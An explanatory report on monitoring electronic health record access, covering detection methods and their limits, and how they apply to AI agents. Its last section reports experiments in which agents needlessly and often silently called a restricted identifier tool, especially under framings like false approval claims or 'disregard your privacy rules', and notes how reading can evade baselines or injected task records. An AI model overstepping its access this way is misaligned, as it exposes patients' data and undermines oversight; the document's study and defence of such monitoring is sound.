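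Repeat accesses account for most of the headline figure. The log contained about 500,000 distinct pairs of user and patient, so the other four million accesses, or 89% of the total, must have been by someone who had already opened that chart during the week. Appointments, visits and documents added only about one percentage point to that 89%. They explained few first accesses because the EHR books an appointment with a doctor and does not list the nurse who works with that doctor.

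To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the log itself to infer who works with whom. If only two people opened a chart, that chart adds 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, to the strength of the link between them. If ten people opened it, it adds 1/100 to the link between each pair. A clustering program then divides the staff into groups whose members have strong links to each other. One group was the cancer center, and another was psychiatry, including the medical students on rotation there that week. The program built these groups from the first six days of the log, and the 94% figure comes from testing them on the seventh.

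An explanation shows that a user had some connection with a patient, but not that the user needed to open the chart. If a nurse looks up her neighbour's chart on Monday out of curiosity, the repeat template explains her second look on Tuesday. The appointment template explains anything Dr Shah reads in Okafor's chart, including psychiatric notes that have no bearing on her kidneys. The group template would explain a look by almost any of Dr Shah's close colleagues.

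The researchers had no list of known misuse, so they could not check how often this happened. Instead, they created a fake log of the same size by pairing users and patients at random, and counted how many fake accesses the templates explained. This test is easy because only about one in 3,000 of the possible pairs occurred in the real log, so a random pair will seldom have an appointment or a shared department. Real snoopers look up relatives, colleagues or celebrities, some of whom will be patients in the snooper's own department. Even with random fakes, adding the order records to the templates that used broad groups cut precision from about 93% to 66%, so the templates explained roughly one fake access for every two real ones.

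Unexplained accesses are not necessarily suspicious. If the seventh day was average, the unexplained 6% would be about 39,000 rows. Anaesthesiology and the nurses who insert intravenous lines throughout the hospital were among the departments with the most accesses that the automatically found templates could not explain. Still, removing 94% of the log considerably reduces a privacy office's work, and a reviewer can read and reject any explanation.

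### Comparing users with their colleagues

Behaviour baselines approach the problem from the other side, by looking for unusual activity instead of a reason for each access.

*Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems* (Chen, Nyemba and Malin, 2012) introduced one of the best-known examples, the community anomaly detection system (CADS), which needs no examples of past misuse. Fabbri and LeFevre describe it as comparing each user with others who open similar records. A heart nurse who shares most of her patients with other heart nurses would look normal, while a billing clerk whose patients overlap with nobody else's would stand out. Unlike a fixed job description, this comparison can adjust as teams change.

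However, this method evaluates users rather than individual accesses. A nurse who opens 200 charts properly and one out of curiosity will still look much like her colleagues. Fabbri made this point in Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, noting that a hospital user can be both good and bad on the same day.

### Learning from labelled accesses

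Software can learn to identify suspicious accesses from privacy officers' past decisions. In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) used two months of access logs and other hospital data to describe each access by 26 features. Privacy officers labelled 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers trained two standard models on these labelled accesses. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while a support vector machine looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes.

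Kim, Grillo and colleagues (2011), in *Anomaly and Signature Filtering Improve Classifier Performance For Detection Of Suspicious Access*, report areas under the curve of 0.911 and 0.949 for the two models in Boxwala and colleagues' study. The area under the curve is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen suspicious access higher than a randomly chosen appropriate one. Boxwala and colleagues also tested the models on 58 outside cases of inappropriate access, of which the models found about 76% and 79%. This is some of the best evidence in the field because the cases were real. But because the set contained only misuse, the test could measure only recall, not how many appropriate accesses the models would have flagged.

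Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, borrowed a method from film recommendation. A film service predicts that a viewer will like a film from what similar viewers thought of similar films. Menon and colleagues treated the chance of a violation like a film rating, with the user as the viewer and the patient as the film. The score for an access is:

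score = f(w·φ + α·β + γ + δ + μ)

Here φ is a list of known features, such as whether the user and patient share a surname, and w is the weight on each. The terms α and β are lists of numbers that the model learns for the user and the patient, and their product captures how that pair tends to interact. The term γ is the user's general tendency towards violations, δ is the patient's tendency to attract them, μ is the overall average, and f converts the total into a prediction. The δ term is useful because some patients attract repeated snooping. The researchers' example is a mother who had octuplets.

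Menon and colleagues tested their method on 34.1 million accesses recorded at two Boston hospitals over six months in 2009. Security experts had labelled 1,504 of these, about one in 23,000, and roughly an eighth of the labelled accesses were violations. The researchers report that their method beat earlier ones, but the way the experts chose accesses to label limits what this result shows. The experts had tended to find a suspicious user first and then label a sample of that user's accesses. As a result, each user's labelled accesses were either all violations or all legitimate, and a model could have scored perfectly by memorising which users had violations. To prevent this, the researchers removed user and patient identities and kept only broad clusters of similar people. The hospital test therefore left out individual histories, which were the main reason for using the method.

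They also noted that security officers tend to label conspicuous cases. A model trained on those labels may learn to find the misuse that officers already notice.

Menon and colleagues add that neither Fabbri and LeFevre nor a 2011 study by Chen and Malin had labelled violations from a real hospital, so neither could measure how much actual misuse it detected. A later paper, *Securing electronic health records against insider threats*, reports 99% accuracy for a support vector machine on labelled data from a UK hospital, but accuracy counts every correct decision. If 1% of accesses were misuse, software that never raised an alarm would also score 99%. According to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, tests on real audit logs remain rare. *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, a Vanderbilt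 thesis, found that simple rules were widely used without any empirical evaluation.

### Sequence models

The methods described so far mostly ignore the order of events. A sequence model learns which events usually follow each other and flags improbable sequences. EHR-BERT, from 2024, applies the design of the language model BERT to health records, with events in place of words. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) describes it as producing fewer false positives than traditional methods, but needing heavy computation and producing alerts that are hard to explain to a compliance team.

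Hoang also describes EHR-BERT's input as clinical events and claim codes. An odd sequence of diagnoses and bills differs from an odd sequence of people opening charts, so the results are weak evidence that such a model would catch snooping. The idea might suit agents because their tool calls form a natural sequence, but it would still need testing on them.

### A simulation from 2026

Hoang's own experiment is recent but small. Hoang simulated eight care providers that share an EHR to find misuse that crosses from one provider to another. The main dataset has about 500 sessions, including 99 anomalies that Hoang injected. A second dataset has about 1,000 sessions, 200 anomalies and extra irrelevant fields.

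The anomalies followed five patterns: access from another provider without a referral, access long after discharge, access at night by day staff, very long or short sessions, and rapid repeated access to one chart. Hoang compared a set of rules with Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers in unlabeled data.

Isolation Forest picks a feature, such as session length, and splits the sessions into two groups at a random cut-off. It then splits each group the same way until individual sessions stand alone. A six-hour session at 3 a.m. might be alone after three splits, while a ten-minute session at 11 a.m. might take fifteen because so many others resemble it. The software repeats the process, in this case building 100 random trees of splits, and treats the sessions that needed the fewest splits on average as the most anomalous.

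Hoang's abstract reports that the rules found every anomaly in the 500-session dataset, for a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.85, and that Isolation Forest raised fewer alerts but had lower recall. The results section contradicts this, giving the rules a recall of 0.00 on the same dataset. Its figures for Isolation Forest are also inconsistent. A recall of about 0.23 and a false-positive rate of about 0.07 work out to 23 correct alerts and 28 false ones, or a precision of about 0.45, but the stated precision is 0.77.

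On the larger dataset, the rules caught 48% of the anomalies, while Isolation Forest caught about 9% and raised 79% fewer alerts. Hoang recommends that hospitals introduce rules first to guarantee coverage, then use Isolation Forest to rank the alerts. This may be sensible, but the guarantee depends on the recall of 1.00 reported in the abstract, which the results section contradicts.

Even consistent figures would be hard to apply to a hospital, because injected anomalies inflate a detector's results. Hoang's rules check for the same five patterns that Hoang injected, so high recall would mainly show that the rules matched their own definitions. Hoang also gave Isolation Forest the true share of anomalies. In a real hospital nobody knows that share, and it is surely far below the one in five used here, which affects how many alerts are false. Real snooping can also look ordinary. A nurse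 who opens her ex-husband's chart for two minutes during her normal shift, at her own hospital, while he is an inpatient, matches none of the five patterns.

Simulated results can vary greatly with the set-up. Yeng and colleagues, who also used simulated logs, report that a decision tree had a precision of 0.655 in one comparison and 0.998 in another, where it was trained to separate malicious from non-malicious behaviour.

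### Explaining an agent's access

None of these studies used a real log with identified AI-agent activity, and Hoang's simulation includes only physicians, nurses and administrative staff. The closest work is a bot detector described in *From Simulation to Healthcare*, which learns the normal volume of requests and raises an alert when a user requests a lot of data in a short time. It could catch an intruder running a script under a stolen login, but also flag a hospital's own agent preparing summaries for the next day's clinics.

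How well the older methods work for an AI agent depends partly on whose login it uses. If the agent works through Dr Shah's session, his appointment with Okafor explains every log entry for her chart, whether the agent reads one laboratory value or twenty years of notes. That explanation is correct, but it covers far more reading than Dr Shah would have had time to do himself.

A service account has no shift or department, and patients don't book appointments with it, so the appointment template can't explain its legitimate accesses. The repeat template still can, but once an agent has opened every chart in the hospital, all of the agent's later accesses count as explained.

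The agent would also distort the inferred work groups. It shares patients with everyone, so the clustering program might put it in almost any group. It would weaken the links between people too. A chart used by only two clinicians adds 1/4 to their link, but only 1/9 if an agent opens it as well. An auditor could avoid this by leaving agents out when computing the groups, provided the log identifies them.

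An agent's task would better explain its access. The path would run from Okafor to her appointment, then to Dr Shah, the request he made, and the agent that carried it out. This requires the log to include a task number and the requester's identity. The task record should come from the doctor's request or the hospital's scheduling software. If the agent writes it, a prompt injection could lead the agent to record a task that justifies whatever it reads next.

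Even this template would not flag authorised bulk access. In the earlier example of the overdue blood tests, past appointments link all four thousand charts to the doctor, so every access is explained. To detect over-reading, the template would have to compare the action in each log row with a list of the kinds of data the task needs. A hospital could write such a list for routine jobs like prior authorisation, but it would be much harder for an open question such as "Why is she so tired?", because a good answer might depend on something in an old note.

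### Baselines for agents

Many of the features in the older models concern human motives and habits. For example, a shared surname may suggest that a nurse is looking up a relative. This feature doesn't apply to an agent itself, but it is still useful if the log names the person who made the request, because a nurse can also look up a relative by asking an agent.

Other features would be misleading when applied to AI agents. In Hoang's larger dataset, the features that most influenced Isolation Forest's scores were a mismatch between providers, the hour of day, the number of recent accesses and the session length. An agent that works overnight for several clinics could be unusual on all four while doing its intended job. Software that compared it with human staff might raise alerts every night.

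A fairer comparison would be with the same agent's earlier work on the same kind of task. An agent could be easier to monitor this way than a person. If a nightly job normally opens about 200 charts and one night opens 4,000, a simple threshold will catch it. But a new version of the model may read more or fewer notes for the same request, and the hospital would then need a new baseline. The comparison also assumes that the earlier work was proper. If the agent has opened whole charts since its first day, the software will raise an alert only when it starts to read even more.

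## Why rare misuse and authorised bulk access are hard to detect

Misuse remains hard to detect even with a baseline designed for agents, for two reasons. Snooping and theft are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms about them, though a better detector helps. Over-reading by agents may be common, but proper work can leave identical entries in the access log, and a better detector doesn't help in those cases.

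### The base-rate problem

The standard account dates from 2000, when Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to security alarms. The rule gives the chance that an alert is genuine, which is the monitor's precision:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, meaning the share of all activity that is misuse, r is recall, and f is the false-positive rate.

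The Michigan log recorded about 4.5 million accesses in a week. If 450 of them, or one in 10,000, were improper, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 405 true alerts and about 45,000 false ones. Its precision would be about 0.9%, so a privacy officer would read about 112 alerts for each improper access found. At an assumed five minutes per alert, reviewing the week's alerts would take about 95 people working full time.

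Changing one assumption at a time shows which of the two rates matters more:

| Assumed monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false-positive rate 1% | 405 | about 45,000 | 0.9% |
| Recall raised to 100% | 450 | about 45,000 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.1% | 405 | about 4,500 | 8% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.01% | 405 | about 450 | 47% |
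| False-positive rate cut to 0.001% | 405 | about 45 | 90% |

Perfect recall barely helps, because nearly all the alerts come from the 4.5 million proper accesses. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer network with a million audit records and two intrusions a day. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a third of its alerts would still be false. He also cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high for his example. The same arithmetic applies to any detector, although the ones he reviewed are long out of date.

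The result also depends on what counts as one event, a difficulty Axelsson himself raised. If the software judged each of the roughly 500,000 user-patient pairs in the Michigan log once, and the 450 improper accesses came from 450 different pairs, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 405 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Precision would rise to 7.5% even though the detector had not improved.

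*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives real alert counts from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The rules flag an employee who opens the chart of a colleague in the same department, a neighbour within half a mile, or someone with the same surname or address. Over 56 working days in 2017, they raised about 460 alerts a day from about 192,000 daily accesses, counting each employee-patient pair once a day. Even if every alert were false, the false-positive rate would be about 0.24%, well under the 1% assumed above. But these rules cover only snooping on people the employee may know, and their recall is unknown.

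Over-reading by agents could be much more common. Suppose that one agent session in five reads more than its task needs. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would then have a precision of about 96%, so the base rate would no longer be a problem. It would still be hard to build such a monitor, and for some kinds of over-reading it is impossible.

### The limit on any detector

Each possible log entry occurs with some frequency in proper activity and some frequency in improper activity. Whatever its algorithm, a detector chooses which of these entries to flag. Its recall is the share of improper activity it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of proper activity it flags.

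The total variation distance is the largest gap between those two shares that any choice of entries could produce. It follows that:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The distance between proper and improper activity is 0 when both produce each entry at the same rate, and 1 when they have no entries in common. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) gives the exact limit on detection: the lowest possible sum of the two error rates (missed misuse and false positives) is one minus the distance. Helman and Liepins (1993), in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, proved that a limit of this kind applies to misuse detectors. An ideal detector can reach the limit, but Helman and Liepins warn that real detectors can fall far short of it.

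Suppose a log records only how many charts an agent opened for each request. All the percentages here are assumed:

| Charts opened | Share of proper requests | Share of over-reading requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 70% | 50% |
| 11 to 100 | 20% | 25% |
| More than 100 | 10% | 25% |

A rule that flags every request with more than 10 charts has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. No other rule gives a wider gap, so the total variation distance between misuse and legitimate requests is 0.2. Even a neural network trained on a billion rows of this log could not achieve a wider gap.

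Authorised bulk access can reduce the distance to zero. In the earlier example, an agent opened 4,000 complete charts just to find overdue blood tests. Another doctor might ask it to search the same patients' notes for signs of undiagnosed kidney disease, which does require reading the notes. If the agent uses the same service account and makes the same tool calls for both tasks, the log entries are the same, so any detector that flags the unnecessary reading will flag the necessary reading just as often.

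Recording the agent's task in each log entry can increase the distance between normal use and misuse. An entry that combines "opened complete chart" with "task: find date of last blood test" would occur almost only when the agent had read too much. Helman and Liepins likewise found that choosing better attributes to record can improve accuracy. Computing a risk score from the existing columns cannot increase the distance, because the score adds no information.

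A mixture of different jobs makes detection harder still. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows this for software that tries to identify essays written by AI. If some students naturally write much as an AI does, a detector that catches most AI essays must also wrongly flag many of those students' essays. A hospital has the same difficulty with jobs such as quality reporting, which properly involve reading thousands of charts. If such jobs make up 5% of proper sessions and their log entries are within a distance of 0.05 of those from over-reading, then by Garland's formula a monitor that catches 80% of over-reading must flag at least 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 3.75%, of all proper sessions. If the hospital allowed no job a false-positive rate above 1%, the monitor could catch at most 6% of over-reading.

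Garland's limits apply to one essay assignment at a time, and the same detector may do well on one and badly on another. A hospital therefore has reason to test a monitor separately on each kind of agent task before trusting a single accuracy figure.

### What a pooled baseline lets through

Pooling many jobs under one login also weakens a behaviour baseline. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* described an early version of such baselines. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a daily count reaches three standard deviations above its mean. The standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies from day to day.

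An alarm might be set to go off when an account's daily record count is more than three standard deviations above its mean. If a clinician opens 40 records a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the alarm goes off above 70, so on an average day she could open 30 extra records without triggering it. If a service account running agents for the whole hospital opens 100,000 records a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000, the alarm goes off above 115,000, so the account could open 15,000 extra records. The service account's daily count varies less relative to its mean than the clinician's does, but the same rule allows 500 times as many extra records.

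These proportions are realistic for pooled activity. Yan and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 8,970, or 4.7%, on the 192,000 daily accesses by all Vanderbilt employees. An alarm set three standard deviations above the hospital's average total would allow about 27,000 extra accesses a day.

Splitting the service account by task makes smaller excesses detectable. Suppose its 100,000 records come from 100 tasks that vary independently, each with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The total still has a standard deviation of 5,000 (500 × √100), because independent variations partly cancel out. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off after 1,500 extra records on a single task, instead of 15,000 on the whole account.

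The hospital should keep the pooled alarm as well. Someone who spread the extra reading evenly over all 100 tasks could open 150,000 records a day without triggering any of the separate alarms. Splitting also produces more false alarms. If daily counts follow a normal distribution, one alarm set at three standard deviations goes off by chance about once in two years, and a hundred such alarms together go off about once a week.

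### How much an agent can read before anyone stops it

The number of records exposed depends on how fast the reader works and how long the reading continues:

records exposed = reading rate × (time to detection + time to response)

Assume that a person opens 60 charts in an eight-hour shift, and that an agent opens two records a second around the clock.

| Time until the reading stops | Person | Agent |
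|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 2 | 1,800 |
| 1 day | 60 | 172,800 |
| 30 days | 1,800 | about 5.2 million |

The agent reads as much in 15 minutes as the person does in 30 days. Michigan staff opened the charts of 124,000 patients in a week, which the agent could do in about 17 hours. At that rate, it could read every record in the hospital in 30 days, many of them more than once.

Yan and colleagues modelled an end-of-day review, which would limit a curious nurse to one day's reading. That is far too late for an agent, which would need only about two hours to read even the 15,000 extra records that the pooled alarm lets through.

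Faster detection doesn't help much if the response is slow. Suppose an agent starts reading records improperly at 2 a.m., the software raises an alert at 2:05, and a member of staff disables the account at 8 a.m. By then the agent has opened 43,200 records, all but 600 of them after the alert. The hospital could have the software suspend accounts automatically, but at the precision calculated earlier, it would mostly suspend agents doing proper work. A rate limit reduces how many records an agent can open before staff respond, without suspending its account.

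Exposure figures count records and don't measure harm. An agent that reads 40,000 charts inside a system the hospital has approved has probably done less damage than a thief who copies 40 charts.

### Slow excess and sequential tests

An agent can also stay under the daily alarm and read a little too much every day. Sequential tests are designed for this, because they add up evidence over time instead of judging each day separately. The best known is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total:

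today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + today's count − mean − allowance)

The allowance offsets ordinary variation, so the total stays near zero in normal operation. If the excess persists, the total rises until it crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm.

If the same service account, with a mean of 100,000 records a day and a standard deviation of 5,000, starts to read 5,000 extra records every day, the ordinary alarm goes off only when normal variation adds another 10,000. That takes about 44 days on average, and by then the account has read about 220,000 extra records. A CUSUM with an allowance of 2,500 and a threshold of 25,000 gains about 2,500 a day, so it goes off after about ten days and 50,000 extra records. If the daily counts are independent and normally distributed, the CUSUM also raises false alarms slightly less often than the ordinary alarm does.

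Small differences become detectable as independent observations accumulate. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves this for AI-written text, and the proof applies equally to log entries. If the total variation distance for one observation is δ, a test on n independent observations can keep each error rate below e^(−nδ²/2). With the distance of 0.2 from the earlier example, about 150 requests would bring both error rates down to 5%, provided the requests were either all proper or all over-reading.

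If proper and improper reading leave identical log entries, δ is zero and a year of data is no more useful than a day's. Like any method that relies on a baseline, CUSUM also misses an agent that has read too much since its first day. Some baselines update as new data arrive, and Axelsson noted that an attacker can gradually teach such a system that illegitimate activity is normal.

If the agent read only 1,000 extra records a day, the same CUSUM would take more than six months on average to raise an alarm, and by then the agent would have read nearly 200,000 extra records. A sudden theft would be over before a daily total was updated, although the hospital could run the test every minute instead. An alarm would show that the count had changed but would not show the reason.

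Waiting for more evidence can also help with the base-rate problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. With the rates assumed earlier, an access that triggers one alert has a 0.9% chance of being improper. If a second monitor with the same rates also flagged it, and the two monitors' errors were independent, the chance would rise to about 45%. But the errors often have a common cause. For example, an agent with an unusual but proper night job may trigger every monitor every night. Waiting also gives an agent that is misusing its access time to read more records, up to 7,200 an hour at the assumed speed.

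### Audit games

The calculations so far assume that misuse happens at a fixed rate, but people who snoop may adjust to the chance of getting caught. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game between a hospital and an employee. The hospital can inspect only some accesses. It announces in advance how likely it is to inspect each kind and how severe the punishment will be, and the employee then chooses the violation with the best expected payoff. The hospital sets the probabilities with that response in mind. It can disclose them because it still chooses at random which accesses to inspect.

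An employee who weighs things up this way will snoop if:

(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

Here p is the chance of an inspection, the gain is what snooping is worth if nobody inspects, and the loss includes the punishment. Harsher punishment allows fewer inspections, but Blocki and colleagues assume it also harms the hospital because fearful employees are less productive. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), they later extended the model to several inspectors who can each check only some kinds of violation. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) used a similar game to decide the order in which to review alerts, and tested it on Vanderbilt's logs.

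Yan and colleagues assign payoffs to snooping, with sizes that reflect an expert's advice. For looking up someone with the same surname, they assume a gain of 400 if undetected and a loss of 2,000 if caught, so an inspection chance above one in six would deter the employee. By the same calculation, deterring snooping across all seven of their alert types would take about 72 reviews a day, given the average number of alerts. Their main example assumes a budget of 50, which covers about 11% of the 460 daily alerts but isn't enough to deter every kind of snooping.

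*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar cut-off in a model of false benefit claims. Claimants misreport if their honest payment is worth less than the best available lie, and otherwise tell the truth. In models like these, a small change in the inspection rate can change behaviour a great deal if it moves people across the cut-off, but otherwise has little effect.

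Warning employees as they open a record can deter more snooping with the same number of reviews. In 2018, Vanderbilt announced a pop-up that asks employees to justify opening the charts of celebrities and other prominent patients. Yan and colleagues worked out when a warning should appear. If a hospital can review 11% of same-surname alerts, it could show a warning on about 65% of them, then review one in six of the alerts with warnings and none of the others. A snooper who sees the warning faces a one-in-six chance of review and has no reason to continue. This stops about 65% of attempts, whereas the same number of reviews spread evenly across all the alerts would deter nobody.

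Warnings also interrupt legitimate work. Vanderbilt users abandoned 18.6% of accesses after a warning. Yan and colleagues treat all these users as legitimate because misuse is so rare, although some may have been snoopers deterred by the warning. Over 15 test days, optimised warnings improved the hospital's expected payoff by 3% to 77%, depending on the review budget and the assumed harm from interruptions. The test used real alerts but a simulated, perfectly rational attacker, so the result isn't evidence that snooping would fall by that much.

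Audit games apply only partly to agents. A doctor who uses an agent to look up a neighbour can still lose her job, so a warning on her screen may deter her, but a warning sent only to the agent may have no effect. The hospital usually cannot punish an outsider who plants a prompt injection, and accidental over-reading involves nobody to deter. Random reviews are still useful for measuring how common accidental over-reading is. If reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen sessions and found 60 in which the agent read too much, the hospital could estimate the true rate at roughly 20%. But the same 300 reviews would probably find no cases of misuse that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

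### Why agents may be easier to monitor than people

These limits depend on how much legitimate activity varies and on what the log records. A hospital has more control over both with agents than with people. A nurse may open a chart because a colleague asked her a question in the corridor, which leaves no record. An agent's nightly job starts from a written instruction and can follow much the same steps each time, so reading more records than the job needs would stand out more.

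In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, a study from outside medicine, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested a general monitor on programs that AI agents had written. The monitor first learned what was normal from 20 runs of each program. In two arcade games and a simulated computing service, it missed 5%, 18% and 0% respectively of the failures that followed a change in the environment. It raised false alarms on at most 3% of runs where nothing had changed, but in 52% to 69% of cases where a change did no harm. A hospital could expect similar false alarms whenever it updated an agent or opened a clinic.

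On a fourth task, compiling a daily report from several apps, the monitor missed 61% of failures because the changes affected formats and identities that it did not record. An access log that does not record tasks has the same problem. The programs were also fixed code, and a language model that chooses each tool call will probably behave less regularly.

Declaring the agent's task in advance would help more than regularity alone. For example, an agent might prepare summaries each night for the next day's patients, opening 200 charts on average with a standard deviation of 20. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would miss up to 60 extra charts on an average night. If the software instead compares the charts opened with the appointment list, it can flag the first chart that isn't on the list. Late bookings would cause some false alarms, but the false-positive rate could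 be low enough to reach the bottom rows of the first table. A hospital could also use the declared task to set the agent's permissions, so that it cannot open the extra charts.

Checking access against the appointment list covers only which patients' charts the agent opened. Detecting unnecessary reading within a chart still requires a list of the data each task needs, which is hard to write for open-ended questions. People can also lie about why they need records. One lawsuit alleges that bulk record requests were falsely presented as being for treatment.

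## Experiments with AI agents on synthetic patient records

Lee and colleagues wrote and labelled the tasks themselves, so they could count over-reading. This wasn't possible in the log studies because real access logs don't record what each task required.

### How the silent-access experiment worked

The researchers generated records for 100 synthetic patients and replaced every name, birth date, Social Security number and other direct identifier with an invented value, called a canary. They kept a list of the canaries. If one appeared in an agent's answer, it could only have come from the tool that returns identifiers.

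The agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results with identifiers and dates removed. The third, the PHI tool, returned ten kinds of identifier at once and was described as restricted to tasks that needed them. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging a patient's kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four were direct requests for an identifier, such as a phone number or an insurance member number.

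Lee and colleagues then tested four versions of the written policy in the agent's standing instructions. As a worst case, the weakest told the agent to gather everything it could with every tool. The second had no privacy rule, the third told it to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, and the strictest was a full policy modelled on the minimum necessary standard. They also framed the request in seven ways. One was a plain request, and in the others the user claimed senior authority, demanded a particular data format, invoked an emergency, asked for the full record first, told the agent to disregard its privacy rules, or claimed without proof that the access had been approved.

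In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call, then wrote an answer from what they returned, with no further calls allowed. One pass through all the combinations took 22,000 trials. Three models each completed five passes, with different wording in each pass, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed one each because of the cost. This made a total of 374,000 trials.

The two main measures cover only the five tasks that needed no identifiers. The rate of unnecessary calls is the share of trials in which the agent called the PHI tool. The silent access rate is the share in which it called the tool and no canary appeared in the answer. If an agent called the tool in 10 of 100 trials and 6 of those answers contained no canary, the rates would be 10% and 6%.

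### Results by model and policy

These are the results for the original wording. The averages leave out the worst-case instruction.

| Model | Unnecessary calls, average of three policies | Silent access, average of three policies | Unnecessary calls, strictest policy | Silent access, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | about 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
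| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 0.2% | about 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The approximate figures follow from others that Lee and colleagues report.

A stricter policy clearly helped, but the framing of the request mattered at least as much. Averaged over the same three policies, the first three models in the table called the PHI tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials after a plain request, and in 43% to 76% when the user claimed that access had been approved. Under the strictest policy, that claim still led to silent access in 38.2% of Qwen's trials and 12.0% of DeepSeek's. With GPT-OSS the claim never led to silent access, but telling the model to disregard the rules did in 7.6% of trials.

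The rates of 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest policy are therefore averages over seven equally common framings, and a hospital's real requests will have a different mix. If clinicians mostly ask plainly, the rate could be much lower. But a developer seeking thorough work could accidentally raise it by instructing the agent to gather all available information before answering, which is close to the worst-case instruction. Under the worst-case instruction, Qwen called the PHI tool in 96.9% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 20.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls.

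By contrast, when told to access identifiers only if strictly necessary, Claude left out 15.4% of the calls that the other four tasks required. A receptionist who asked such an agent for a patient's phone number would sometimes not get it. A hospital that compared models only on unnecessary access would miss these omissions.

The unnecessary calls didn't noticeably improve the answers. On a four-point scale for clinical completeness, answers written after an unnecessary call scored between 0.002 and 0.137 points lower on average than the others, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A language model assigned the scores, and a second model agreed with them only moderately, so a small benefit is still possible.

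Lee and colleagues estimated that in 8% to 30% of unnecessary calls, depending on the model, the model's written reasoning before the call included an acknowledgement that the tool would access PHI. However, the two language models that checked the classification agreed on this category only 54% of the time. A model's written reasoning also does not reliably show what caused its behaviour.

### What an output filter would have caught

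Under the strictest policy, 48% of DeepSeek's unnecessary calls, about 85% of GPT-OSS's and 93% of Qwen's left no identifier in the answer. A DLP filter that inspected only answers would therefore have caught 52%, about 15% and 7% of these calls, respectively, even if it recognised every identifier.

The strictest policy also made the output filter less useful for GPT-OSS and Qwen. The share of their calls that were silent averaged about half across the three policies but was much higher under the strictest one. Under that policy, Qwen called the PHI tool in 6.7% of trials, but identifiers appeared in only about 0.5% of its answers. A hospital that judged the policy by its output filter would underestimate unnecessary access by a factor of about 13.

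Moving the filter to the tool's reply would not solve this, because it would find identifiers in every reply from the PHI tool, including those needed for the other four tasks.

The shares of silent access may be slightly too high, because Lee and colleagues searched the answers for exact canary values and parts of them, and could have missed a reworded identifier. They don't treat silent access as harm to a patient. In most of these cases, the identifiers would have reached only the model and its logs.

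### Checking each call before it runs

Lee and colleagues next tested three pre-execution gates on the 5,188 calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the strictest policy, 1,356 of which were unnecessary. For the first gate, DeepSeek judged its own calls in a separate step. For the second, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Both models received the user's request, the policy, the tool's description, the proposed call and DeepSeek's reasoning, but no patient data. The third gate was a fixed rule that allowed a call if the researchers had labelled the task as needing identifiers.

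| Gate | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek judging its own calls | 0.9% (12 of 1,356) | 1.3% (48 of 3,832) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% (22 of 3,832) |
| Fixed rule for each task | 0% | 0% |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of trials. The first gate cut this to about 0.02%, and the others cut it to zero. All 12 unnecessary calls that DeepSeek allowed came from trials in which the user had told the agent to disregard its privacy rules. A gate that reads the user's request is exposed to the same pressure as the agent, even if the gate uses a second model. Claude, however, made no such error here.

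The wrongly blocked calls could be the larger problem in practice. If a service account made 100,000 necessary calls a day, about 570 would be wrongly blocked at Claude's error rate. Some of those would probably come from clinicians waiting for an answer.

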